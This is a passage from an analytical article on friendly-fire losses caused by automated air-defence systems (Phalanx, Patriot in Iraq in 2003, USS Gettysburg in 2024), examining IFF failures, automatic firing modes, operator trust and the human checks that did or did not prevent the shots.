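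The ship may already have had such a safeguard. Japanese defence officials complained to reporters that the gun "was supposed to be programmed so it could not shoot down the plane". They didn't explain how this would work, and they spoke before the investigation blamed the two officers. The crew may have thought the software would protect the jet, which could have made them less careful.

Later versions of the Phalanx have a camera aligned with the barrel, which shows the operator what the gun is aiming at. Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS* dates this upgrade to 1999 and describes its main purpose as defence against small boats, so it was probably not a response to the Yugiri accident. Still, in clear weather, anyone watching the picture could have told a twin-engined jet from a target two metres long. A C-RAM operator could use the camera to check the radars, though it shows only what is in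 the line of fire at that moment.

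## Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly jets. A missile hit a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and killed both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two losses, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that he believed had targeted him.

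### A missile system with two modes

A Patriot battery, or fire unit, has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck. *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television report (Riggs, 2004), described the officer in control sitting in the station beside a second soldier, who used a joystick to select tracks on the display and start identifying them. Battalion headquarters has its own mobile command centre, where a tactical director oversees several batteries.

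Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He thought the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered. He called Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling units not to use automatic mode.

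That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for operators to manage each step. Hawley wrote that the Army came out of that war "very full of itself" about Patriot. Its confidence rested on success rates of up to 80 per cent claimed by the military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that congressional auditors later credited Patriot with at most 4 of 47 Scuds, or 9 per cent.

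In 2003 the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries, and four allied countries provided another 22. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. The crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Friendly jets were therefore in danger mainly when the system wrongly identified something as a missile.

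### One minute to decide about the Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, puts the loss at 02:48 local time on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in Britain. Scharre dated it 24 March, apparently by mistake. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres).

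A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display showed an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

Scharre wrote that the battery was in a mode that required human approval, which fits the British account of a crew deciding whether to fire. Hawley traced both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode but didn't say which mode this battery was in. The two accounts may be compatible, because Hawley described the batteries in the later incident as in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. A battery could perhaps have used automatic mode for those missiles and still required approval for other targets.

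Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. A minute is more than three times the 17 seconds in the C-RAM example, and the decision to fire on the Tornado didn't depend on calculating angles. The British board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But crews had learned to recognise generic threats, and had little practice with false alarms or with the particular weapons Iraq might use. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who found the simulated battles unrealistically busy, "so all it trains you to do is just react".

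Waiting would also have been risky, because if the missile had been real, the crew could have lost the radar and perhaps their lives.

### Why the jet looked like a missile

The software classified a track partly by its flight profile. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British board thought the programmers should have used much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

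A longer list of threats can make a system mistake a friendly jet for a missile, as an invented example shows. Suppose the enemy's only such missile approaches at 600 to 900 metres per second. A rule written for that missile would exclude a jet descending at 230 metres per second. If the programmers add a foreign missile that flies at 220 metres per second, they have to lower the rule's speed limit, and the jet then fits the rule. The wider rule protects the battery against a weapon the enemy may not own, but it increases the risk to every returning pilot.

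A correct IFF reply would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft used both Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The British board suspected that poor communications had made the codes hard to get.

The Tornado's equipment had a fault. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. It also ruled out that the navigator had switched the equipment off, though Riggs heard that Patriot crews had early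 rumours blaming the dead men.

The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The summary does not settle how much of the transponder failed, so it is unclear how much the codes mattered. They could have saved the aircraft if the power failure affected only Mode 4, but not if it disabled the whole transponder, because the battery would then have received no reply even with the right codes.

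The crew also had very little outside information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers radioed battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery. Without their own data link, they saw only part of the air picture. The board considered that a crew with a fuller picture would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

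C-RAM's "do not engage" sectors would have failed here too, unless another source had identified the Tornado. The battery had a single track and had labelled it a missile, so its software had no friendly aircraft to block a sector around. A data link could have shown that the supposed missile was in the same place as a returning jet.

### The route home

Coalition planners had set up routes to manage air traffic. UPI (2003) described these "airborne highways" and reported more than 1,000 aircraft a day. The Patriot battery shot down the Tornado even though its crew had followed the published heights and speeds for returning to Ali Al Salem.

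The British board found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners who wrote the return procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which arcs their missiles covered. The pilot followed the procedures and flew a profile that matched the battery's criteria for an attack.

There was also a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure, and that depended on a cockpit warning that might never come on. The board thought the written instructions on flying without IFF were misleading as well.

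Divided command may have made the mismatch harder to spot. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriots. Both headquarters had liaison staff, but the board still listed a breakdown in planning and communication among the causes. It recommended closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who ran operations in that airspace.

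The Defense Science Board later called for safe return corridors in addition to better IFF. A corridor protects an aircraft only if it is in the battery's procedures or software as well as on the pilot's map. Someone must also decide what the battery should do if a real missile comes down the same path.

### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

NBC News reports that the F-16 incident happened two days after the Tornado was lost and that the pilot's missile damaged the radar. Scharre writes that it happened one day after the loss and that the missile destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt.

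Accounts also differ on whose mistake it was. The Defense Science Board wrote that the pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Fox News reported that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* counted the case as one of three in which Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. Air defence radars normally track friendly aircraft too, so tracking the F-16 doesn't prove that the battery had classified it as a missile or was about to fire.

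The pilot may not have been able to tell the difference. Coalition pilots already had reason to be wary of Patriot. Lieutenant Nathan White, who later died in the F/A-18, wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". Fear of anti-radiation missiles had made Patriot crews readier to shoot at a jet, and the Tornado's loss could have made other aircrews readier to shoot at a Patriot radar.

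### Missiles that weren't there

Patriot radars also showed missiles that didn't exist. Riggs spent the weeks before the invasion with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait and repeatedly saw false tracks. Once, soldiers were watching what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

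A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem earlier. According to an internal Army report, which the Army had posted online by mistake, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer there couldn't reproduce the false tracks, so crews couldn't practise recognising them.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that each target would get a second look. Hawley explained that a battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

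Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the military should have gone much further and stood Patriot down until it knew why the system was shooting down planes. That would have protected pilots but left soldiers exposed to ballistic missiles, which intelligence officers expected to carry chemical warheads.

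The standby order had a less obvious flaw. Moving a launcher to ready could simply prepare it to fire, but if the battery was in automatic mode and tracking something it had classified as a missile, the same action would make it fire.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, White's F/A-18 and another were near Karbala, south of Baghdad, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the classification. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target.

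Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, found that these reports had made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). But the two batteries used the same type of radar and software, so one source of interference could have fooled both. If it did, the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

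Riggs's unnamed sources said the crew in the targeted battery saw a ballistic missile symbol unlike any earlier false track, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. The radars also showed friendly aircraft in the area. An operator could have called up the track's details to see whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone had checked.

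Hawley gave the fullest account of how the launch happened, and he said nobody knowingly ordered it. In his account, the tactical director at the command centre told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The director either didn't know that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot what would follow, and the first available launcher fired automatically. The Washington Post, summarising Central Command's findings, reported instead that the command centre had ordered the launch. NBC News quotes a passage that falls between these two accounts, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", violating procedures in the process.

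No source gives the exact time the soldiers had, but it was apparently a matter of seconds, compared with a minute in the Tornado case. White had less than ten seconds. According to his father, who had the account from Navy officials, White radioed that he could see two launches, two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles.

### Two explanations for the same shot

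Investigators never fully established why the missile hit White's aircraft. Central Command concluded that both batteries had detected the jet and taken it for a missile, but didn't explain how a radar could confuse the two. Hawley believed that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was nothing. The PAC-3, the newer of Patriot's two types of missile, has to hit its target directly, so it switches on its own seeker as it gets close. On Hawley's account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be in the area.

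Scharre gave the same explanation as a possibility, but his source was correspondence with Hawley, so it isn't independent support. He added that the interference may have come from a non-standard arrangement of the radars in the field. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, which would explain the poor evidence.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the software misread the jet, checking its speed or receiving a correct IFF reply might have prevented the launch. If the software was tracking interference, IFF couldn't have helped, because a false track has no transponder and, like a real missile, would not reply. The crew would have needed another way to find out that there was no missile.

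A blocked sector around the F/A-18 could have stopped the launch in either case, if some part of the system was tracking the jet correctly. The sector would have had to be much larger than one for a gun, because a missile with its own seeker can turn towards anything it finds, while shells stay close to the line of fire. It would have had to include every point from which the seeker might pick up the aircraft.

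Minutes or seconds later, another battery had to make a similar decision about White's wingman. According to Riggs's sources, this battery was about 100 miles farther south, and on its screens the jet's label suddenly changed from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. The crew had orders to launch, but it had more time, and its officers waited to examine the flight data. The wingman returned safely to the carrier.

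The next day, the display at the battery that had fired at White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. It had the authority to shoot, but by then its officers didn't trust the system, so they held fire. The sources believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

If these reports are accurate, they are the best support for Scharre's view that people kept the Patriot errors from multiplying. The soldiers who had just fired couldn't have learned anything from the result, because their radar showed a destroyed missile and they were celebrating. A different crew, which had more time, protected the wingman.

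### Where the inquiries differed

The British board blamed no single cause for the Tornado's loss. It listed eight contributory factors:

- the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
- the rules of engagement for them
- Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's autonomous operation
- its IFF procedures
- the fault in the Tornado's IFF
- aircraft routing and airspace control
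- orders and instructions

The first five concern Patriot or the way the Army used it, and only one concerns the aircraft's equipment. When Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, presented the findings to Parliament, he also said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

Central Command gave the transponder much more weight. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported on the same day that officials attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's IFF. The two inquiries had shared their evidence, so they differ mostly in emphasis. Both accepted that the jet hadn't replied. But the American announcement didn't mention that a broken transponder is far more dangerous when a system treats silence as a sign of hostility.

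The Defense Science Board saw the IFF failure as a problem across the whole force. It wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that this was hardly a surprise, since many training exercises had shown the same problem. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The Tornado's fault therefore looks less like bad luck, although the public summary gives no failure rate for Mode 4.

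None of the investigations found the Tornado's killers negligent. The crew had followed their procedures, and the British board criticised the procedures themselves.

The F/A-18 case was more contentious. Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures but decided against disciplinary action. Its findings took more than 20 months to publish because its commander had asked for a review. Hawley reported that an Army board of inquiry had recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The director's order was a mistake, but the Army had given him a control that could fire a missile when he meant only to prepare one.

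White's father, who had been a pilot in Vietnam, didn't want the soldiers punished. He was angrier that nobody had warned pilots that friendly aircraft were appearing as missiles on Patriot displays.

### A rare mistake among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

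Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly jets, so 18 per cent of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable, according to Scharre. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, of which Patriot shot down about 1 in 20,000. If every flight had come within view of all of the roughly 60 batteries, they would have had about 2.5 million chances (60 × 41,000) to misidentify an aircraft. The real number was lower, though the board still put it in the millions.

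The rate per engagement matters to a crew that has just received an alarm. The following example uses invented error rates to show how far the crew could trust an alarm if the software recognised all nine real missiles but also mistook a small share of the 41,000 friendly flights for missiles.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
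|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and crews trained to trust them, suited heavy missile attacks but not a month in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Simple arithmetic, which the Board did not include, supports this finding. At that ratio, four out of five alarms would be false even if a classifier were right about 999 friendly flights in 1,000. In a heavy attack with 1,000 real missiles and the same number of friendly flights, only 4 per cent of its alarms would be false.

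The proportion of false alarms in 2003 may have been higher than the table shows. Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks, and if even 100 of them reached the crews as alarms, about 1 in 12 alarms would have been for a real missile.

### Hawley on unwarranted trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to establish vigilance at the right time in a job with "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane commanded Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school. Hawley's study of the Patriot losses grew out of Vane's question.

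Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and hadn't prepared its crews to supervise it. After the 1991 war, the Army had cut the crews' training and put less experienced people in the control stations. The remaining training was largely rote drills, which an Army board of inquiry also criticised. Hawley thought such drills made the operators as brittle as the software, able to handle little beyond the situations they had rehearsed.

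Patriot's design made supervision even harder. In automatic mode, operators had few ways to influence an engagement without taking over completely. An operator who had been watching passively for hours then had to work out what the system was doing before correcting it. Hawley argued that with a poorly trained crew, any automated system becomes fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require. He had also come to doubt that any amount of training would be enough, because people are so bad at this kind of monitoring.

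Hawley wrote that he had warned against automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The 1992 version was unpublished, and the published one came out in 2005, so an outsider can't easily check how specific the prediction was.

Trust also varied more than his summary suggests. Riggs saw a battalion commander angrily demand that Raytheon explain the false tracks, and a soldier whose unit had shot down a real missile said he had at first wondered whether it was real. Two of the crews in Riggs's account doubted the display and held fire. Unlike the crew that killed White, they had more time or fresh experience of a fatal error. Better training might have made the soldiers more sceptical beforehand, as Hawley wanted, but it couldn't have enabled them to tell which alarms were false.

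Hawley did not want to abolish automatic mode. He accepted that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people, and that an operator who trusts the machine too little could also be dangerous. He recommended what he called prudent use. Crews should learn from experience when to trust the system, practise on difficult cases, and work with equipment that designers have tested with real users early enough to change it.

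### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, made the quickest reform. After White's death, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controller specifically authorised the shot. Hawley pointed out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for this to work, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot fired no more missiles during the campaign and, luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

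The British concentrated on the aircraft. The board made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF after take-off by exchanging a query and reply with a control authority, and that engineers should modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The test would probably have exposed ZG710's fault if the fault was present by then, and a warning would have let the crew use the lost-IFF procedure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence reported that work on the recommendations was under way.

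The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, better sharing of the air picture, and software and displays that gave Patriot operators more control. It expected Patriot to merge gradually, by about 2015, into MEADS, a new system with all-round radar coverage and better links to other units. In 2017 Hawley still described Patriot's problems in the present tense. Better IFF and data links do not fully prevent friendly fire, since an American cruiser with newer versions of both shot down a Navy jet over the Red Sea in 2024.

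Hawley thought the most important change within the Army was its admission that the system could be wrong. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators how to question the system's classification of a track. But courses didn't become much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes seen in Iraq.

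Scharre was more optimistic, writing in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems in the system and in training that led to the losses. Hawley's account, published a year later with a preface by Scharre, deserves more weight, at least for the period up to 2017, because it is more detailed and Hawley had watched the tests.

### Did these losses shape C-RAM?

In a footnote, Scharre suggested that the Patriot losses help explain why C-RAM has both automatically blocked sectors and a human check. He noted that the Army designed C-RAM after 2003 and wrote that "one can understand" why it would want two safeguards. He cited no design document or statement from anyone in the programme, so the connection is his own inference.

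The dates fit well with the idea that the Patriot losses influenced C-RAM's safeguards. The request for C-RAM came from Iraq in June 2004, the month after the British and American findings on the Tornado, while Central Command was still reviewing the F/A-18 case. Air defence officers involved in C-RAM almost certainly knew about both losses. But the Army had enough reason to be cautious without them, because it was putting a rapid-firing gun beside its own runways, and the shipboard Phalanx had shot down an American jet in 1996.

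If the designers did have Patriot in mind, the human check was the less obvious lesson, because by Scharre's own account a person had approved the shot at the Tornado.

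## Aircraft lost to their own side in the Red Sea in 2024 and over Kuwait in 2026

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet and the other narrowly missed. On 2 March 2026 three American F-15Es came down over Kuwait, and early reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. All eight people who ejected in the two incidents survived. In both cases people, not a weapon in automatic mode, appear to have decided to fire.

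### A cruiser that had rarely sailed with its carrier

The Gettysburg was responsible for air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman's group of ships. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the fullest press account of the Navy's 152-page investigation.

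The cruiser and the carrier had deployed together but spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The ships had planned to train together for ten days before leaving home, but a shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast cut this to two. One official told the investigators that the group had just worked down a list of exercises, with no time to repeat any that failed.

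The Gettysburg entered the Red Sea on 18 December and had no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on the 21st. Members of its watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the jets would return or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's aviators wrote an air defence plan for the night, but it didn't reach every unit involved, and the group's air and missile defence commander, presumably the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, never fully approved it.

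The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns. The switch put more friendly jets in the air near the ships than the cruiser's crew had planned for, and the crew already had a poor idea of when the jets would return.

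### Two missiles in about a minute

The strikes began around 5 p.m. Greenwich time, which is three hours behind Yemen. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the Gettysburg lost Link 16, the radio network on which American ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities. The ships spent several hours fighting off drones and cruise missiles, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Then the defending jets received orders to return.

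While they were on their way, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew watches the air picture and controls the weapons. A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew reduced the coverage of the main radar, which can harm a helicopter at close range. They restored the coverage only shortly before they opened fire. The radar on the carrier's early-warning aircraft, an E-2D Hawkeye, was malfunctioning. Some people on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed. Two were still in the air and appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

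The cruiser fired its first missile, an SM-2, at about 11:25 p.m. Its target was a two-seat F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets and was approaching the carrier. The pilot and weapon systems officer watched the launch and assumed that the missile was chasing a drone. Then it changed course towards them. They ejected, and the pilot heard the missile explode just after his parachute opened.

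About a minute later the crew of a second F/A-18, which had taken fuel from the first, saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and was close to ejecting. "Give it one more second," he told his weapon systems officer, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one to two aircraft lengths behind them. The Aviationist gives a similar distance of 100 feet (30 metres).

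The first warning came at 11:25, almost as soon as the firing started, when the strike group's legal officer noticed the blue symbols of friendly aircraft on a track that the crew had labelled as an enemy missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, for which the Navy's code word is "Bittersweet". But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who follows the fighting on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

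Most of that delay did no harm, because the Gettysburg fired nothing after 11:26. To stop the second shot, an order would have had to reach the cruiser within about a minute of the first. The Patriot crew had about as long to decide whether to fire on the Tornado in 2003.

### The software safeguard that didn't work

The Gettysburg had a software safeguard with the same purpose as C-RAM's blocked sectors. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis combat system, described it in Station HYPO's February 2025 essay *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile launch, the ship automatically sends the target a query in Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF. If the target replies correctly, the system prevents the crew from firing.

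C-RAM's safeguard protects a region of sky, and this one protects an identity. It doesn't need to know exactly where the jet will be in four seconds, but the reply has to get through to the software that controls the missiles. Eyer believed that on this night it hadn't. Relying on people he did not name, he wrote that the ship's software tended to hold up three kinds of message:

- Mode 5 replies
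- the positions that friendly aircraft report over Link 16
- identifications that the crew made from an aircraft's radar emissions

He added that the Navy had rushed the software into service and had not told the crew about the faults.

Eyer was writing ten months before the Navy published its findings, which support much of his account. Investigators quoted by TWZ said the IFF equipment showed old data, failed to show Mode 5 replies and didn't match them to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines the radar data of several ships. They also listed a fault in the Link 16 position reports. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem connecting IFF to Aegis was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected ships across the fleet. The Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shooting. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed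 to the decision to fire, which seems wrong unless "mechanical" excludes software and electronics.

Parts of the Navy knew about the faults. According to CAPSS, an Indian institute for the study of air power, the IFF, the radar-sharing network and Link 16 all had known problems when the ship deployed. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online reports that early in the deployment the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the ship work with others. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that the sailors who had just come on shift did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

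That false belief was dangerous because it changed what a missing reply meant. Suppose ten tracks are approaching the ship, eight of them returning jets and two of them missiles. Missiles never reply. If f is the share of jets whose replies fail to reach the screen, the share of silent tracks that are really jets is

8f / (8f + 2).

| Jets whose reply does not reach the screen | Silent tracks that are jets |
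|---|---|
| 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 67% |

These figures are invented. An operator who believes the equipment is as good as in the top row will treat a silent track as almost certainly a missile, but if it is really as bad as in the bottom row, the track is twice as likely to be a jet. Telling the new shift about the fault would have been easy and might have made them much more hesitant to fire.

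The rules that night made a missing IFF reply even more dangerous. Eyer wrote that in such an attack the defending ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", which reverses the normal "weapons tight" rule. That makes sense when cruise missiles are approaching, because a crew that waits for proof that a target is hostile may lose the ship. But it also means that a fault in the crew's own IFF equipment can be enough to get a friendly jet shot down.

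A "do not engage" sector would probably have failed too because, as with the Tornado, the software did not recognise any track as friendly. Closing a sector around every unknown track might work for a gun that shoots at mortar bombs, but it would have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at real missiles.

Eyer also claimed that an operator had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. The ship then lost track of the jet, and when the radar found it again, someone labelled it a "vampire", an incoming missile. If this is right, the crew had identified the aircraft and then lost the identification. Software would struggle to restore it from position alone, because in a hypothetical three-minute gap a jet flying at 130 metres per second would cover 23 kilometres. A person could have remembered that a friendly jet was due back, but the change of shift made that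 less likely.

### Who could have stopped the firing

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. His decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They judged it against everything the ship knew, and The Washington Times quotes them on "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. But they found that Hodges had lost track of the situation, that his team couldn't help him regain his understanding of it, and that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his choices. Task & Purpose quotes their conclusion that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot.

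His own team came closest to stopping it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that subordinates who had doubts didn't press them hard enough. Eyer gave two possible examples. One was the operator who had received the Mode 5 reply. The other was someone who had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Neither example appears in the main press accounts of the investigation, so both rest on Eyer's sources.

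People on the carrier could have intervened too. The admiral's staff practised "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts without asking and the staff can veto it. This is like having a human on the loop, except that the staff supervise a crew instead of a machine, and it works only if they speak before the missile arrives. Eyer wrote that one person on the carrier announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to get through the noise. TWZ, citing the investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

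A C-RAM operator may have only the software's display to go by. The strike group had independent information in several places, including on a legal officer's screen, but it did not reach the person deciding whether to fire. Similarly, an air traffic controller's warning that a helicopter has just taken off will not help a gun crew if it goes out on a busy circuit that nobody is listening to.

The second missile fits poorly with Scharre's comparison of human approval to a circuit breaker. The investigators wrote of "decisions to shoot", so somebody seems to have made a separate decision about the second jet, repeating the same mistake about a minute later. Whoever approved it still believed that missiles were coming in, and the first hit would have looked like a success. Requiring approval for each shot can stop a run of errors only if the person approving learns of the first error before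 deciding on the next shot.

### The third jet

The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Air Force Times and the Business Insider article report this without giving a reason, and the Navy blacked out much of the report before releasing it.

The crew may have realised what they had done. Warnings were already spreading by 11:26, which fits, though the same crew had missed earlier calls. In that case the circuit breaker worked, but only after two shots. Or a Mode 5 reply may finally have reached the fire-control software, which would then have blocked the launch. The third jet may also have landed or moved out of reach before the crew had finished preparing the shot, in which case neither safeguard prevented it. "Targeted" may not mean that anyone had decided to fire.

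### Fatigue, training and blame

There is less evidence for fatigue than for the other causes. The Business Insider article mentions only that it may have played a role. Navy investigators did name fatigue as a contributing factor in a different accident, the carrier's collision with a merchant ship seven weeks later. The cruiser's crew were probably tired, since it was the middle of the night and they had been under attack for hours. But a rested crew looking at the same screens might well have made the same mistake.

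The evidence on training is much stronger, and some of it suggests that responsibility extended well above the ship's own command. Eyer wrote that the Gettysburg had performed badly in the exercises meant to certify it for deployment, and that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers. That is again hearsay, but Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, took part of the blame in his comments on the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group from its equipment problems and lack of practice. He thought a proper assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were told.

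The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ report that it relieved him, but Eyer insisted that the Navy hadn't fired him. He took this as a sign that responsibility spread far beyond the ship. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held all the operators involved accountable but refused to publish the details. The jets' crews had earlier been unhappy about what they saw as a lack of accountability. An account by the pilot who ejected appeared on social media, and the investigators attributed such leaks to the aviators' anger that nobody was preventing a repeat.

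The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives as well as correcting the software. Because so much of the report is blacked out, outsiders can't tell whether the training addresses the failure to pass on a warning within a minute, which new software alone would not fix.

### What shot down the F-15Es

The three F-15Es went down over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March 2026 (7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait). They were taking part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that had begun on 28 February. Antena 3's Romanian report *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) records that Central Command's first statement blamed Kuwaiti air defences. The statement said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. Iran claimed to have shot the jets down, but General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer,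 told reporters that it "was not from hostile enemy fire".

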